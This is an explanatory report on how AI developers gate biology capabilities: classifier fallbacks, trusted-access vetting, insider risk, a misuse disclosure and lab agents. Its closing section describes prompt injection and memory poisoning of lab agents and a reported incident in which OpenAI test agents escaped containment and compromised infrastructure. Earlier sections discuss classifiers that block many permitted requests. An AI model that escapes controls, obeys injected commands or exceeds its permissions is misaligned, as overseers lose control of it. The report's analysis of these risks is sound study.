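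A suitable trial would use harmless tasks and randomly assign people to three groups, all with access to a laboratory. The first group would have only the internet, the second would also have a chatbot, and the third would have the same model connected to the laboratory's data and machines. Comparing the first two groups would show what the chatbot adds, and comparing the last two would show what connecting it to the laboratory adds. Running the trial once with novices and once with experts would test whether the answer depends on the user. Hong and colleagues have made only the first comparison, for novices, with models from 2025.

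Such a trial looks expensive but feasible. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than it cost to make one of the leading biology question sets, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Trials with experts would be more difficult because expert teams are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and dual-use work needs closer oversight. The results would also go out of date quickly. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running.

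## How AI developers decide who gets biology capabilities

Without waiting for such a trial, AI developers have had to decide who may use their models for biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have arrived at similar two-track systems. The public gets a model whose safety classifiers limit its help with biology. Organisations that pass a review get a stronger model, or the same model with fewer restrictions.

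Anthropic mainly offers members of its trusted access programmes the same model that the public gets, with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only those members can use Mythos 5.1, as with the first Fable and Mythos pair. OpenAI has two programmes. One loosens the safeguards on the general-purpose models it sells to everyone, and the other offers GPT-Rosalind, a separate model built for the life sciences.

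As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's newest models were the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2. On a general test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the public version is nearly as good for most scientific computing.

For designing new proteins that bind to a target, however, an approved scientist's advantage over an ordinary subscriber comes mostly from the missing safeguards and only slightly from the better model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 succeeded at this task 85.1 percent of the time. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less powerful Opus line, scored 82.6 percent on the same test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 percent.

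### How a request reaches a weaker model

Suppose a subscriber asks Fable 5 a question about biology. A classifier checks whether the request is for a task that Anthropic restricts and whether the model is producing something harmful. If the classifier finds no problem, Fable 5 answers. If it fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological ability, and the user sees that this has happened. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback. (The Irish Times named the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback model in September, but Anthropic's own account from August names Opus 5.)

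Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups. The classifier is meant to stop clearly harmful requests and dual-use requests, which include professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. As a safety margin, Anthropic also stops a third group of requests that are very probably harmless. Fable 5 answers the rest.

The safety margin exists because legitimate and harmful work can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a classifier that stopped only openly harmful requests would miss the people who are most important to catch.

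Widening the margin catches more harmful requests, but because these are so rare, it also blocks many innocent requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Imagine a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A classifier that blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the others will block about 10,000 innocent requests, which is about 99 percent of everything it blocks. If Anthropic widened the margin to catch 98 harmful requests, and this raised the share of innocent requests blocked to 5 percent, the classifier would block another 40,000 innocent requests to catch three more harmful ones.

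That could still be worthwhile if one of the three would have led to a catastrophe, which is essentially Anthropic's argument. The company says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else." This is a developer's judgment about capability and isn't backed by a trial like Active Site's. Anthropic also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. States are a weaker reason than lone attackers for restricting a public model, since RAND thinks well-resourced groups might get around access controls anyway.

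A fallback also protects people only if the second model is much less useful to an attacker. The protein-design scores suggest this isn't guaranteed, because an Opus model with no safeguards came within three percentage points of Mythos 5.2. As the weaker models improve, Anthropic has to rely more on the fallback model's own safeguards and less on its lack of ability.

### The August change

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers objected as soon as they learnt that the model would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Users also complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards. Some sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

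Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration. It said that a precise classifier takes time to develop, and that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who have no interest in biology. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, although it meant that biologists faced restrictions so that other users could have the model sooner.

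On 7 August, Anthropic announced a better classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment. It then made new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products.

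A cut of that size matters most in long tasks, where an agent makes many requests and any one of them can interrupt the work. If each request had a 2 percent chance of causing a fallback, an agent that made 50 of them would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one interruption. Reduce the chance per request by 85 percent, to 0.3 percent, and the chance of an interruption falls to about 14 percent. (The 2 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that each request is independent of the others.)

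The 85 percent figure does not show whether the change made Fable 5 less safe. A developer can reduce fallbacks by training the classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which need not let more harmful requests through, or by blocking less, which probably will. Anthropic says its new classifier is more discerning, but its announcement gives no figures for the harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

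Most of the benefit went to people other than research biologists. Patients can now ask about their test results, students can ask about biology, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In describing its protein-design experiments, Anthropic says that Claude can reduce the time and computational expertise that complex scientific tasks require. This helps small laboratories with no programmer, but restrictions on biology requests can block them too, because a classifier that has only the text of a request can't distinguish these laboratories from other users.

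### What OpenAI asks of applicants

Trusted access gives AI developers information they otherwise lack about who is asking. OpenAI publishes the most detailed terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which is both an application form and a contract, and covers the company's mainline models. An organisation applies through a named person, who must have a verifiable identity, a real connection to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a logistics company that wanted help with virology should expect to explain why.

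The permitted purposes are broad. They include developing vaccines and treatments, public-health work, data analysis, supervised teaching, and investors' research before they put money into a life-science company. However, approval covers only the activities described in the organisation's application.

OpenAI also asks about safeguards against misuse by the organisation's own staff. The applicant ticks boxes to declare that it has ways to report misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The applicant must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI may demand more documents at any time and can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

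Much of this relies on the applicant's word. Under the contract, OpenAI can ask for evidence, but the contract does not mention inspections. A false statement is a breach of contract, and most customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. A real drug company would take these penalties seriously because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but a front company set up only to get access would not, so OpenAI has to rely mostly on identity checks to stop impostors.

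Approval loosens the model's limits without removing them. Under what appears to be an earlier version of the programme, approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still blocked content associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI's usage policies still applied, and the company said it would monitor closely for abuse, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Only selected institutions with a service agreement could join then, and they had to ask their account representative for an application. The newer form also accepts applications from organisations that have no agreement with OpenAI.

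GPT-Rosalind is for organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have their own governance and controls against misuse. They must also keep the model in a secure environment and restrict it to approved users. Rosalind Biodefense extends the offer to those working on defences against biological threats.

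At its launch, GPT-Rosalind had an uneven advantage over general-purpose models. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in a test of research skills. OpenAI also tested it on unpublished RNA sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th percentile at generating new sequences.

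If a model produces ten attempts, a laboratory can make and test all ten to find the best, but someone without a laboratory has to guess. Scoring only the best attempt therefore overstates the model's usefulness to people who can't tell which one it is. For approved users with laboratories, the model may be more useful than the score of a typical attempt suggests.

### What Anthropic asks, and what it keeps watching

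Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. Anthropic says the programme lets life-science professionals use its Mythos, Opus and smaller Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The programme therefore loosens restrictions on models that the public can already use, and also gives access to one that the public can't use.

The programme reportedly offers teams a standard grant for a year and single projects a high-risk grant for six months. A shorter grant makes sense for riskier work because staff and plans change, and someone has to review the project again before renewing it. Tying the grant to one project also makes unrelated requests easier to notice. The risk added by the high-risk grant depends on which blocks it removes. A dishonest grantee could do far more with access to all dual-use biology than with access to only the subject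 of the approved project.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, even for approved users. Drug companies have reason to dislike this, since their questions may reveal what they are working on. Anthropic plans an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses that stay in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep them on Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for biologists.

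The planned system would remove one of the main reasons for a company to refuse monitoring. But it could make an investigation harder if Anthropic had to ask the customer for the records, particularly if the suspect worked there and had access to them. Thirty days is also short compared with most biology projects. Someone who spread worrying questions over six months might never have more than a few on file at once, unless the automated monitoring had flagged one early.

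| Programme | Who may apply | What applicants must show | What approval changes | Controls that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mainline models | Organisations doing biology research | Identity, authority, a suitable purpose, controls on insiders | More detail on dual-use subjects, with weapons-related content still blocked | Monitoring, 24-hour notice of misuse, suspension at OpenAI's discretion |
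| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Public benefit, good governance, secure access | A specialised model with stronger biology | Approved users only |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Verification by Anthropic | Access to Mythos, and looser biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | 30 days of stored data for Mythos by default, and grants that reportedly expire |

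All three programmes depend on the institution to supervise its own people. OpenAI checks the person who applies, but the institution decides which of its scientists need access and has to notice if one of them misuses it. This is practical because a university knows its staff far better than an AI company does, but it means a developer's vetting can be no more effective than the management of the laboratories it approves.

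Google DeepMind gives access to trusted partners, and a developer can also choose an institution itself instead of inviting applications. In October 2026, the UK AI Biosecurity Lab obtained a pledge of access to models. A developer dealing with a single known laboratory has little doubt about who the user is and can agree on rules for that laboratory's work. Choosing laboratories individually would not scale to thousands of university departments, so larger programmes need forms and standard terms.

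### Companies that judge their own customers

The companies that decide who is safe enough to use these models also make money from the people they approve. OpenAI's early partners for GPT-Rosalind included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and its published prices for the model took effect on 5 October. From then on, turning down a suitable-looking applicant meant turning down revenue. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

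Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it is becoming a biology company. It has its own wet lab, and in June it announced plans to start drug programmes, doing early research in areas that traditional companies don't find financially attractive. It has also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on its board, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Some of the laboratories that apply to Anthropic may therefore compete with it or with Novartis, and those that have to describe an unpublished project to get a grant are telling a possible rival about it. None of this shows that Anthropic has misused an application or favoured a partner, but a neutral body would not have the same temptation to do so.

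A company has financial reasons to refuse applicants as well as to approve them. Anthropic was preparing in September for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. A biological attack by one of its approved customers would cost it far more than it could earn from that customer. Fear of such an attack could make it too strict with unfamiliar applicants, who bring in less money and look riskier than a large drug company. On this view, the conflict of interest is more likely to result in unfairness to small laboratories than in reckless approvals.

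Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company is "always balancing" the improvement of its models for medicine against careful deployment. Outsiders can't check this statement of intent. The launch of Fable 5 is better evidence, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology even though it must have known that customers would complain. It loosened the restrictions about two months later, possibly because it had improved its classifier, listened to its customers, or both.

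Government involvement could reduce the conflict, because the government has no sales to gain from an approval. Before the verification programme opened to applicants, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was setting up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. But the government's own interests may not match those of scientists in other countries. According to Anthropic's announcements, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period and then returned, once export controls had been lifted, for "a set of US organizations" that the government had approved.

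### Smaller and poorer institutions

OpenAI's conditions suit organisations that already have a compliance department. A large drug company can easily assign someone to monitor insider threats, review access every few months and divide sensitive duties among several people. A start-up with three scientists has little room to divide duties, and the person monitoring insider threats might also be the one most likely to pose a threat. The promise to cover OpenAI's legal costs is also more daunting for an organisation with few assets. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally make this promise, but it offers no similar exemption to small charities or companies.

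Relaxing these conditions for small laboratories would also relax them for anyone who could pose as one. A fairer option would be to let a small laboratory apply through a larger institution that handles the monitoring. OpenAI's terms do not explicitly rule this out, but they are written for customers that run their own controls.

Price is probably a smaller obstacle than paperwork for most laboratories in rich countries. At the listed starting prices, a project that used 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens on Mythos 5.2 would cost about $600 ($400 for input and $200 for output). Many laboratories spend more than that on supplies in a week, but it could be a serious expense for an underfunded one, and an agent that works for days can use far more tokens.

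Anthropic has responded to unequal access largely by lowering the cost for scientists. It has offered scientists around the world 10,000 places on a subscription plan for a year. Standard places are free, and places with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. A laboratory's lead scientist, or principal investigator, must register from an academic or nonprofit institution and can then add the rest of the team. Any researcher may also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project.

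The offer is generous, but it does little about the restrictions on biology. When Anthropic announced it, researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus-class models for professional work, whatever they paid. A free subscription helps biologists who can't afford Claude but not those who can't pass the vetting, and scientists without a principal investigator to register on their behalf can't get a free place.

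OpenAI responds that much of what scientists need is available outside the restricted programme. An unvetted scientist using the free Life Sciences plugin with a mainline model loses very little on routine jobs. Someone studying a dangerous local virus loses more, because dual-use subjects are the ones reserved for approved users.

Scientists outside the United States had to wait nearly five months before they could apply for GPT-Rosalind. Scientists worldwide can now apply, but a developer still has to verify institutions in countries where it may have no staff, no knowledge of local laws and no easy way to check a registration document. The sensible response is to ask for more evidence, which takes time. Nobody outside the companies can say how unequal the system is without figures on how many applicants from each country are approved and how long they wait.

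### How good the vetting is

An approval system can be fair and free of conflicts of interest and still accept people it should reject. The most important measure is the share of dishonest applicants it approves. OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 explain how to apply but report no test of how often the checks fail.

The figures that a company could most easily publish would not fill this gap. A high rejection rate might mean that the checks are careful or that they needlessly exclude honest scientists. A record with no detected misuse would be only slightly more informative. If Anthropic approved 900 teams and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about one team in 300 (by a standard statistical rule, three divided by 900 at 95 percent confidence), even if its monitoring never missed anything. That rate is not very reassuring when one attacker could do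 enormous damage.

Outside testers could directly measure how well the checks work by submitting fictitious applications, with the company's consent but without telling the staff who review them. If three of 30 fake organisations were approved, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 10 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 27 percent. That is imprecise, but it would show whether the vetting stops most impostors or hardly any. The testers could also submit applications from genuine small laboratories to see how many the company wrongly rejects.

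Developers already let outsiders examine some other parts of their safety work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the lack of any disclosed outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, and argues that Anthropic's main claims warrant independent verification. The review is about what the model can do, but its argument applies at least as well to the vetting of users. If Anthropic has underestimated the model, the checks on who may use it matter more, and Anthropic designed those checks too.

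Companies have good reasons to keep parts of their vetting private. A detailed account of what reviewers look for would help an impostor prepare, and applications contain confidential research plans. Companies could still publish an overall failure rate, or show the details to an auditor who keeps them secret.

Even vetting that misses some dishonest applicants could leave approved users safer, as a group, than the public. If one in a million people had harmful plans, both among the public and among applicants, and the checks caught 80 percent of those applicants, approved users would be about one-fifth as likely as the public to have such plans. But attackers who know that approval gives access to a less restricted model have a reason to apply. If that made them ten times as common among applicants as among the public, the same checks would leave approved users twice as likely as the public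 to have harmful plans. Many approved users also have laboratories, which would add to the risk.

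## Whether misuse can come from inside a vetted institution

A developer could turn away every dishonest applicant and still end up helping an attacker, because it approves organisations rather than the individuals who use the model. A university's good reputation is weak evidence of what each of its employees intends.

Misuse can come from a vetted institution in four ways: an employee may be malicious, an account may be stolen or shared, the institution may be a front, or a legitimate institution may serve a state weapons programme. A check that works well against one of these may be useless against another.

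### Which checks bear on which failure

Verifying a scientist's identity and institution doesn't stop a malicious employee, because both are real. The institution might reduce the risk by screening people before giving them access, requiring a second person to approve risky work, and keeping records that the user can't edit and somebody else reads.

An approved account can be misused even if everyone at the institution is honest, because a thief may be using it. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That was cybercrime, but a thief could exploit a biology account in the same way. Sharing an account is more innocent and probably more common. A researcher might lend a login to a visiting student just to save time, but then the developer no longer knows who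 is asking, and the records name the wrong person. Background checks on staff don't address either problem. Individual accounts, strong sign-in checks and alerts about unusual locations are much more useful.

A front organisation obtains things for someone whom a supplier would refuse. Its internal controls offer no protection, because the person who is supposed to report misuse is part of the scheme. The developer has to find out from outside sources who owns and funds the organisation, what it has published and whether its laboratory exists. Anthropic describes a conventional weapons case in which a user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but could not identify which one.

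A legitimate institution that serves a state weapons programme is the hardest to catch, because it has genuine staff, premises and publications. Its scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said some scientists learnt the truth only when promoted into an inner circle. Most of the staff could therefore have sincerely told an interviewer that their work was basic or defensive.

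Even someone who knew everything about a programme's research might not be able to tell whether it was offensive. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but its policy still allowed research into their offensive aspects where defence required it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, on wartime mosquito research at the Dachau concentration camp. He says research that assesses a threat is "especially hard to categorize as offensive or defensive," and he and another scholar still disagree about the Dachau research decades later. Funding, military ties and government intelligence are better guides than the content of the experiments, but an AI company can see only some of them.

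### The anthrax letters

The best-known case of suspected misuse by an insider is the anthrax attack of 2001. That autumn, someone mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to American media offices and two US senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax, 11 from inhaling the bacteria and 11 through the skin. Five of the people who inhaled the bacteria died.

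After seven years, the FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. He died by suicide in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing to charge him, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, no amount of vetting the institution would have prevented it. The laboratory had a good reason to keep anthrax, and Ivins had spent years working on vaccines against it. He would not have needed a supplier, a false identity or AI.

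The scientific evidence against Ivins was weaker than the FBI had claimed. Investigators used genetic methods, some of them new, to link the bacteria in the letters to a flask in his care. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed this work and agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain. But the science alone could not establish the anthrax's source, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated."

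The committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion. It reviewed only the science, while the FBI also used detective work, including records of when Ivins was in the laboratory. But other people also had access to the flask, so even a certain match would not have shown who used it. An AI system's logs would have the same limitation. They could show which account was used to ask a question and when, which would shorten the list of suspects, but investigators would still have to prove who was using the account.

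### Personnel reliability programmes

The American military developed personnel reliability programmes to identify people who should not have access to nuclear weapons, and later extended them to staff who handle dangerous pathogens. Before giving someone access, officials check the person's background and medical history, test them for drugs and interview them. Supervisors and colleagues must then report any change that might make the person less reliable, and an official can suspend access during an investigation.

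Civilian laboratories in the United States have a lighter form of vetting. Anyone who handles select agents must pass a federal check against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep assessing them afterward.

These programmes can find a criminal record, a false qualification, a drug problem or a colleague who has started making threats, but not an intention that someone has never revealed. They are also bad at catching people who change after passing and hide it well. They don't protect against a state weapons programme, because the officials who judge a scientist's reliability may work for the same state.

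Ivins's case shows how much vetting depends on information reaching the right official. In 2011 a panel of behavioural experts, given access to his psychiatric records by a federal court, concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. But the panel knew that the FBI blamed him, and warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Most people with a psychiatric history never harm anyone, and a programme that treats such a history as a threat may reduce safety by discouraging scientists from getting treatment.

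It's hard to tell how well these programmes work, because the attacks they are meant to prevent are so rare. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, decided against recommending a formal national programme. It found too little evidence that such programmes reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on laboratories.

These programmes select people for screening mainly by their access to pathogens, but in a laboratory that connects an AI agent to its equipment, a programmer may be able to direct the agent and its robots without entering the room where the samples are. Such a laboratory should probably screen the people who can instruct the agent as carefully as those who handle the samples.

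### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published its report on 10 September 2026 and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons before. Most of the working scientists in the report's five cases had some link to a government or a recognised institution.

| Subject of the research | Institutional link | What the safeguards did |
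|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Apparently civilian researchers, but with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application, though Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | A credible research institution outside the United States | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Let Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour |
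| Venoms | A state-supported research programme | Let most of the work through |
| Toxins | A national research programme | Let most of the work through |

"Blocked" therefore accurately describes only part of what happened. In three of the cases, the classifier largely let the work proceed, and Anthropic later banned accounts. The stated reason for banning the venom and toxin researchers was that they had used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

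Anthropic observed the requests, the documents users shared, and signs that users were hiding their location or identity. It inferred from Claude's later help with the chikungunya project's research documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It also inferred from the labels on the bird flu group's data that the group probably had samples of the virus.

The purpose of the research remains unknown. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, originally a New York Times article. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work on the virus.

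The cases are also weak evidence that AI made anyone more dangerous. Anthropic judged that Claude's help to the bird flu researcher was mostly clerical. Claude contributed more to the orthopoxvirus application, supplying the central hypothesis and the experimental design as well as the prose. But writing a grant application quickly is very different from doing the research, and the project aimed to weaken a virus.

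### The critics

Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic itself did not go that far. Koblentz disagreed with Weber's view, according to Wain-Hobson in *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He said nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme.

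Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, doubted that the work was suspicious. He told the journal Science that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to the Greek news site Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Other sceptics questioned how much Claude had contributed. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, said he had seen no example of work that scientists couldn't have done without AI, though he thought AI made such work possible for more people.

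Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virus research, thinks the sceptics are complacent. He points out that in all five cases the researchers tried to hide who they were and get round the safeguards, which conscientious scientists do not do.

His argument has some force, but concealment is weaker evidence of a weapons purpose than it looks. Anthropic does not serve these researchers' countries, so a scientist there who wanted Claude's help with cancer research would also have had to hide their location. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The toxin case is harder to explain this way, because the researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports, which evading a location ban would not require. Official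 secrecy or fear of rivals might explain that instruction, so even this case is only suggestive.

### Where the disclosure leaves the comparison

These scientists had institutional backing but used a general-purpose service, so a comparison of amateurs using chatbots with professionals using laboratory systems leaves them out. Anthropic does not describe any of them connecting Claude to laboratory instruments, so the disclosure is not evidence about laboratory integration.

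None of these users had gone through a vetted programme, and none of the biology cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, so the cases are also not evidence that vetted programmes fail. Anthropic concludes from the cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

That conclusion is reasonable, but vetting would have to do more than confirm identities. Several of these researchers could probably have passed an identity check without lying, because they were scientists at real institutions with plausible medical aims. A rule excluding people by country or military ties would have kept them out. Weber wants such a rule for Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing biological weapons. It would exclude many harmless scientists along with the dangerous ones, and it would miss a weapons programme that worked through an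 institution in an approved country.

### Single requests and patterns

A single request rarely reveals intent because honest and harmful projects can need the same help. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* therefore recommends safeguards that look for patterns across many requests, but looking for patterns helps less than one might expect.

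As a hypothetical example, suppose that one user in 100,000 is malicious, and that a certain request is twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. After one such request, the chance that the user is malicious is only about one in 50,000. After 20 requests, each independently twice as likely to come from a malicious user, the odds have doubled 20 times and the chance is about 91 percent.

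The requests may not be independent, however. An honest virologist who makes the first request will probably make most of the other 19, because they all belong to the same project. Twenty questions about one virus may therefore be hardly more informative than one, and a system that counted them separately would flag virologists for doing their normal work.

A pattern of behavior is informative when honest work would not normally produce it. Examples include drifting from the project an institution approved, continuing to try after repeated refusals, and describing the same work differently to different people. In the chikungunya case, one blocked request prompted the investigation, but Anthropic was worried by the combination of the proposed research and the military institute where it would take place.

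A vetted laboratory can compare a scientist's requests with their approved project, which the developer of a public chatbot usually can't do. This works only if someone keeps the records long enough to see a pattern.

### The cost of watching more closely

Anthropic argues that researchers' accidental disclosures can help governments prepare for biological threats, and it shared its chikungunya findings with government authorities. Sharing such information may well improve security, but it gives honest laboratories another reason to dislike monitoring, besides the risk of exposing unpublished work to a possible rival.

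The anthrax investigation also shows that a wrong suspicion can harm a scientist. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, the US attorney general publicly called another researcher, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". Hatfill, who was innocent, sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. An AI company reading conversations has much less evidence than the FBI, which had witnesses, search warrants and physical evidence.

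Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, saying that identifying people could expose them to harm. Some of the coverage was less careful. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents the weapons purpose as established. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all of the roughly 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, although Anthropic had called most of them ordinary. If the names had been public, all of these groups might now be under suspicion, most of them for ordinary research.

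Some scientists object to AI companies making these judgments at all. Andersen worries that a company can decide a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down." In June 2026, before the disclosure, an anonymous biologist made a harsher complaint in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, published on the writer Cremieux's site. The biologist accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with "poor public evidence of biological competence."

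A developer can reduce the harm from its mistakes by matching its response to the strength of its evidence. Pausing access to one capability while a biologist reviews the case does little harm to an innocent researcher, provided the review is quick and the researcher can respond. Reporting someone to the authorities can end a career, so it should require much more evidence unless the danger looks immediate.

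The developer also has to decide whom to contact, which depends on what it thinks has gone wrong. If it suspects an employee, the institution's security officer can compare the requests with the approved project. If it suspects a stolen account, the account's owner can often confirm or rule this out by phone. But if the institution itself is a front or part of a weapons programme, calling it would only warn the people responsible, and the developer would have to go to a government with evidence that may be no stronger than Anthropic's was.

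## Whether an AI agent stays within its laboratory permissions

Malicious employees, account thieves and front organisations mean to misuse a laboratory's AI system. An AI agent could also cause harm in a laboratory where everyone is honest, because it chooses some of its own steps, and even careful vetting of users can't prevent this.

### How an agent can cause harm for honest users

Consider a routine experiment that measures how much protein is in each of 40 samples. Researchers at Genentech have tested an agent on this kind of measurement, using Anthropic's hardware standard to coordinate a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. (The 40 samples and the mishaps below are invented.)

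An agent exceeds its instructions when it does something nobody authorised. If it ran short of a chemical, it might order more or use supplies that belong to another project. It could do this without anyone tricking it, simply by treating a limit as an obstacle to finishing the task.

A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes hidden commands in a web page or document for legitimate instructions. An attacker can also corrupt an agent's memory, so that it carries a false premise from one task to the next. In the protein experiment, a hijacked agent might send unpublished results to a rival without exceeding its permissions, if the laboratory had allowed it to read the data and send messages.

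An agent can also reach a hazardous result while pursuing a permitted goal. This is unlikely when it is only measuring protein, but suppose the scientist then asks it to make the protein more stable, and it proposes a version that is stable but also harmful to people. Software that only checks permissions would let this through because every step was allowed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their Toronto chemistry system, whose checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is dangerous.

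Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one, running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent, or releasing a pathogen. This is reassuring about the present, but few laboratories let AI agents control instruments, so they have had few opportunities to do any of this.

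### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence about whether agents respect limits comes from computer security. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had given the agents difficult hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than its public models have, and had tried to keep them off the internet. The agents got around those controls, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that, without proper safeguards, agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed."

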